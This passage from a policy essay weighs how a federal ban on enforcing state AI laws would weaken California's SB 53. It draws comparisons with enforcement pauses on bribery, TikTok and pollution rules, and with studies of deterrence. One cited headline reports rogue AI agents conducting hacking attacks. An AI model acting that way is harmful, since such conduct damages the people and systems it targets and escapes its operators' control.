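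One likely reason for avoiding SB 53 is that its rules on frameworks and misleading statements concern catastrophic risk, while the Unfair Competition Law covers deception about any subject. Money does not clearly explain the choice. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the $2,500 penalty for each violation would apply to each defendant separately, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and comply with court orders, which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

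A ban on enforcing SB 53 would therefore have changed little about California's largest AI safety case so far, though it might have limited the orders a court could make. But one year without a penalty does not show that there would never be one, because the law is new, investigations are confidential, and Bonta is hiring for this kind of work. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters interview from February 2026, describes a program to strengthen his office's AI expertise. Speaking about a separate investigation of xAI, Bonta said that stopping a practice did not excuse a company for what it had already done. He might well take the same view of SB 53 and pursue earlier violations after a ban.

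If the chance of payment is 5 percent rather than 30, the expected penalty in the $7 million example is $350,000 without a ban and about $56,000 with one. The ban still removes 84 percent of the expected penalty, but that is less than $300,000.

### Laws that stayed in force without enforcement

Federal officials have paused enforcing several laws without repealing them. None of these pauses closely matches a ban on state AI enforcement, but they give some idea of how companies respond.

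The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new investigations or enforcement actions under it for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception. The department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines. Bribery remained illegal throughout, and the limitation period is five years, so a company that paid a bribe in March 2025 could face charges until 2030. In April 2025, Bonta warned businesses that California could treat such bribes as unlawful practices under its Unfair Competition Law.

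It is hard to tell whether companies paid more bribes during the pause, because bribes are secret and the pause lasted only four months. Companies still had good reason to comply with the bribery law, because prosecutors had much longer than that to bring charges. A ten-year ban on enforcing SB 53, by contrast, would last ten times as long as California's probable limitation period.

Companies' behavior is easier to observe with TikTok. A 2024 federal law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Penalties were up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for about 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores just before the ban took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and later extended the pause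 several times.

Apple and Google waited until 13 February to restore TikTok, after U.S. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. In later letters, the government gave up its claims against the companies. But some of the firms that hosted TikTok's service had resumed work on 19 January, before Trump took office, relying on his public promise. The companies may have responded differently to the same law and promise because they differed in how much risk they would accept or how much they stood to lose.

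Apple and Google's caution suggests that a temporary pause can leave some deterrence in place when later penalties could be ruinous. That is less likely under SB 53, because its $1 million cap would deter a large company less. The promises in the TikTok letters also went further than the House moratorium, which contained no release from past claims.

The 2020 relaxation of environmental enforcement is the closest parallel to the paperwork duties in the state AI laws. On 26 March, the US Environmental Protection Agency said it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing and reporting if the COVID-19 pandemic was the cause. The policy, which ended on 31 August, did not suspend the limits on pollution itself.

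In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson studied the consequences by comparing changes in air pollution between counties with many industrial sites that report toxic releases and counties with few. If pollution in the two groups moved in parallel before the announcement and diverged afterward, the relaxed policy is a plausible cause. They estimated that pollution rose by about 12 percent in the more industrial counties relative to the others.

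This result suggests that companies may take less care with dangerous activities when they no longer expect penalties for failing to monitor and report them. That would be worrying for SB 53, which works almost entirely through documents and reports. But Persico and Johnson measured air pollution, not individual companies' violations. The pandemic was also changing traffic, work and production, perhaps differently in industrial counties than elsewhere. Their estimate is evidence that relaxed enforcement can matter, but it can't show how much an AI developer would change its behavior.

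The strongest evidence on what a penalty can add to deterrence comes from Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005). They studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that in the year after a state regulator fined a mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill. An extra inspection had only a small effect, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

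Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a fine changes what every company believes about the regulator. Becker's calculation for a single developer leaves this out. If California won a $1 million penalty from one AI company, its rivals might raise their own estimates of the chance that they would have to pay, so the case could deter far more than the size of the penalty suggests. An enforcement ban would prevent that first case. The finding also suggests that officials could not make up for lost penalties by sending letters or publishing reports.

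The comparison is imperfect. The mills had numerical discharge limits and regularly reported their discharges, so regulators could easily identify violations. A breach of an AI framework may be a matter of interpretation, as it was in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. There are also only a few large frontier developers, and their lawyers already watch the attorney general closely, so they might learn less from one penalty than the mills did.

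### What would still restrain developers?

Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so most would probably keep some kind of framework during a ban, partly to protect their reputations. The Midas Project's complaint led to national news coverage and a detailed public defense from OpenAI within days, without any action by the state. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He could make that argument only because OpenAI had published its promises.

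Reputation is a poor substitute for penalties when reports are confidential, because the public does not know what happened. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot use records requests to obtain the incident reports that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed. Customers would probably not notice if a developer stopped filing these reports during a ban, or stopped filing summaries of risk from models used only inside the company.

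Employees could fill part of this gap. An engineer who knows that her company has concealed an incident can still tell the attorney general during a ban, and her report might lead to a suit under another law or after the ban ends. But the company would have less reason to fear her report than it would without a ban, when the report could lead directly to a penalty. She might also reasonably doubt that it was worth risking her job to report a violation that no state official could act on during the ban.

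Contracts may preserve some of the pressure, depending on whether the state law is dormant or federal law has displaced the duty. Suppose a developer sells a hospital access to a model and promises in the contract to comply with all applicable laws. If SB 53 is dormant and the developer publishes no framework, the hospital can argue that the developer has broken the contract. It would struggle to prove a financial loss but might be able to cancel. If federal law has displaced the duty, the developer has broken no law and the argument fails.

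The same distinction affects company directors. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may not knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. Shareholders can sue directors who do. A board could safely ignore a displaced duty, but a board that ignored a dormant SB 53 would take a risk that Becker's calculation leaves out. However, no court has applied this rule to a state law that Congress has made unenforceable.

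An enforcement ban aimed at states would not affect suits under federal securities law, which a company selling shares to the public can face if it misleads investors about its safety practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a November filing for Anthropic's planned public share sale, in which the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. This warning suggests that insurers, who often impose safety conditions on the businesses they cover, may have limited influence over the worst risks.

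That complaint is an example of pressure from outside government. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law, asking for court orders and arguing that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. States have also sued under general laws. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with cases alleging that OpenAI's chatbots harmed children and deceived adults. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight. Some of these suits could cost a developer far more than SB 53's penalties, but they mostly follow harm or a public scandal, so they give a developer less reason to report a danger that nobody else has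 noticed.

Other states' frontier AI laws would not replace California's during a ban. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies such laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the House wording would have stopped all three states from enforcing them. Foreign laws would still apply, including the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for companies that break its rules on general-purpose models. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, 3 percent is almost $2 billion.

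A developer that sells its most powerful models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks whatever Congress does about state AI laws. But the European rules rely heavily on documents that companies give to regulators, so Americans might not have access to the same information. The rules also wouldn't require a developer to report incidents to California.

The companies' newest US commitments carry no legal penalty. In September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House, which CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as a voluntary promise of "robust internal controls". A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, or perhaps a deception suit if it had misled customers.

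### Do small penalties add anything?

The penalties may add little deterrence, since a company that can earn back the maximum in minutes may treat it as a business expense. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes SB 53 as weakened by industry lobbying, and the law's critics can point out that it did not require a report of the Hugging Face hack. On this view, an enforcement ban would remove a mostly symbolic threat.

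A small penalty can even make behavior worse. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents began to see lateness as a service they could buy. When the centers dropped the fine, lateness stayed high. By analogy, a developer might come to see $1 million as the price of breaking a safety promise, and might not regain its earlier reluctance to break one after a ban removed the penalty.

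An important weakness of the analogy is that the parents paid the fine automatically and nobody accused them of breaking the law. A penalty under SB 53 would require the state to prove in a public lawsuit that a company had broken its safety commitments. The judgment could do the company more damage than the payment, because customers could cite it when renegotiating contracts and investors could cite it in their own suits.

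Supporters of SB 53 also value the penalties because they turn voluntary promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a developer could abandon its framework and answer only to public opinion. Now the state can ask a court to decide whether the developer kept its promises. OpenAI's response to the Midas Project shows the difference this can make. The company defended its reading of particular words in its framework and said it had complied with the law, although no official had publicly accused it of anything.

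This argument is stronger for promises that are easy to keep. A developer gains almost nothing by filing an incident report late or leaving a required topic out of its framework, so even a small chance of a public penalty may make it careful. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to determine a decision that could delay a major release, where the company's reputation, its customers and European regulators probably matter more.

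It is less clear how much legal force the duties would keep without the penalties. Company lawyers usually advise clients to obey the law whether or not anyone is enforcing it, and they would still have reason to give that advice about SB 53 during a ban. But after several years in which no state could sue, executives might treat the advice as optional. The pauses in enforcing the bribery law, the TikTok law and the environmental rules were too short or too different to show how quickly that would happen.
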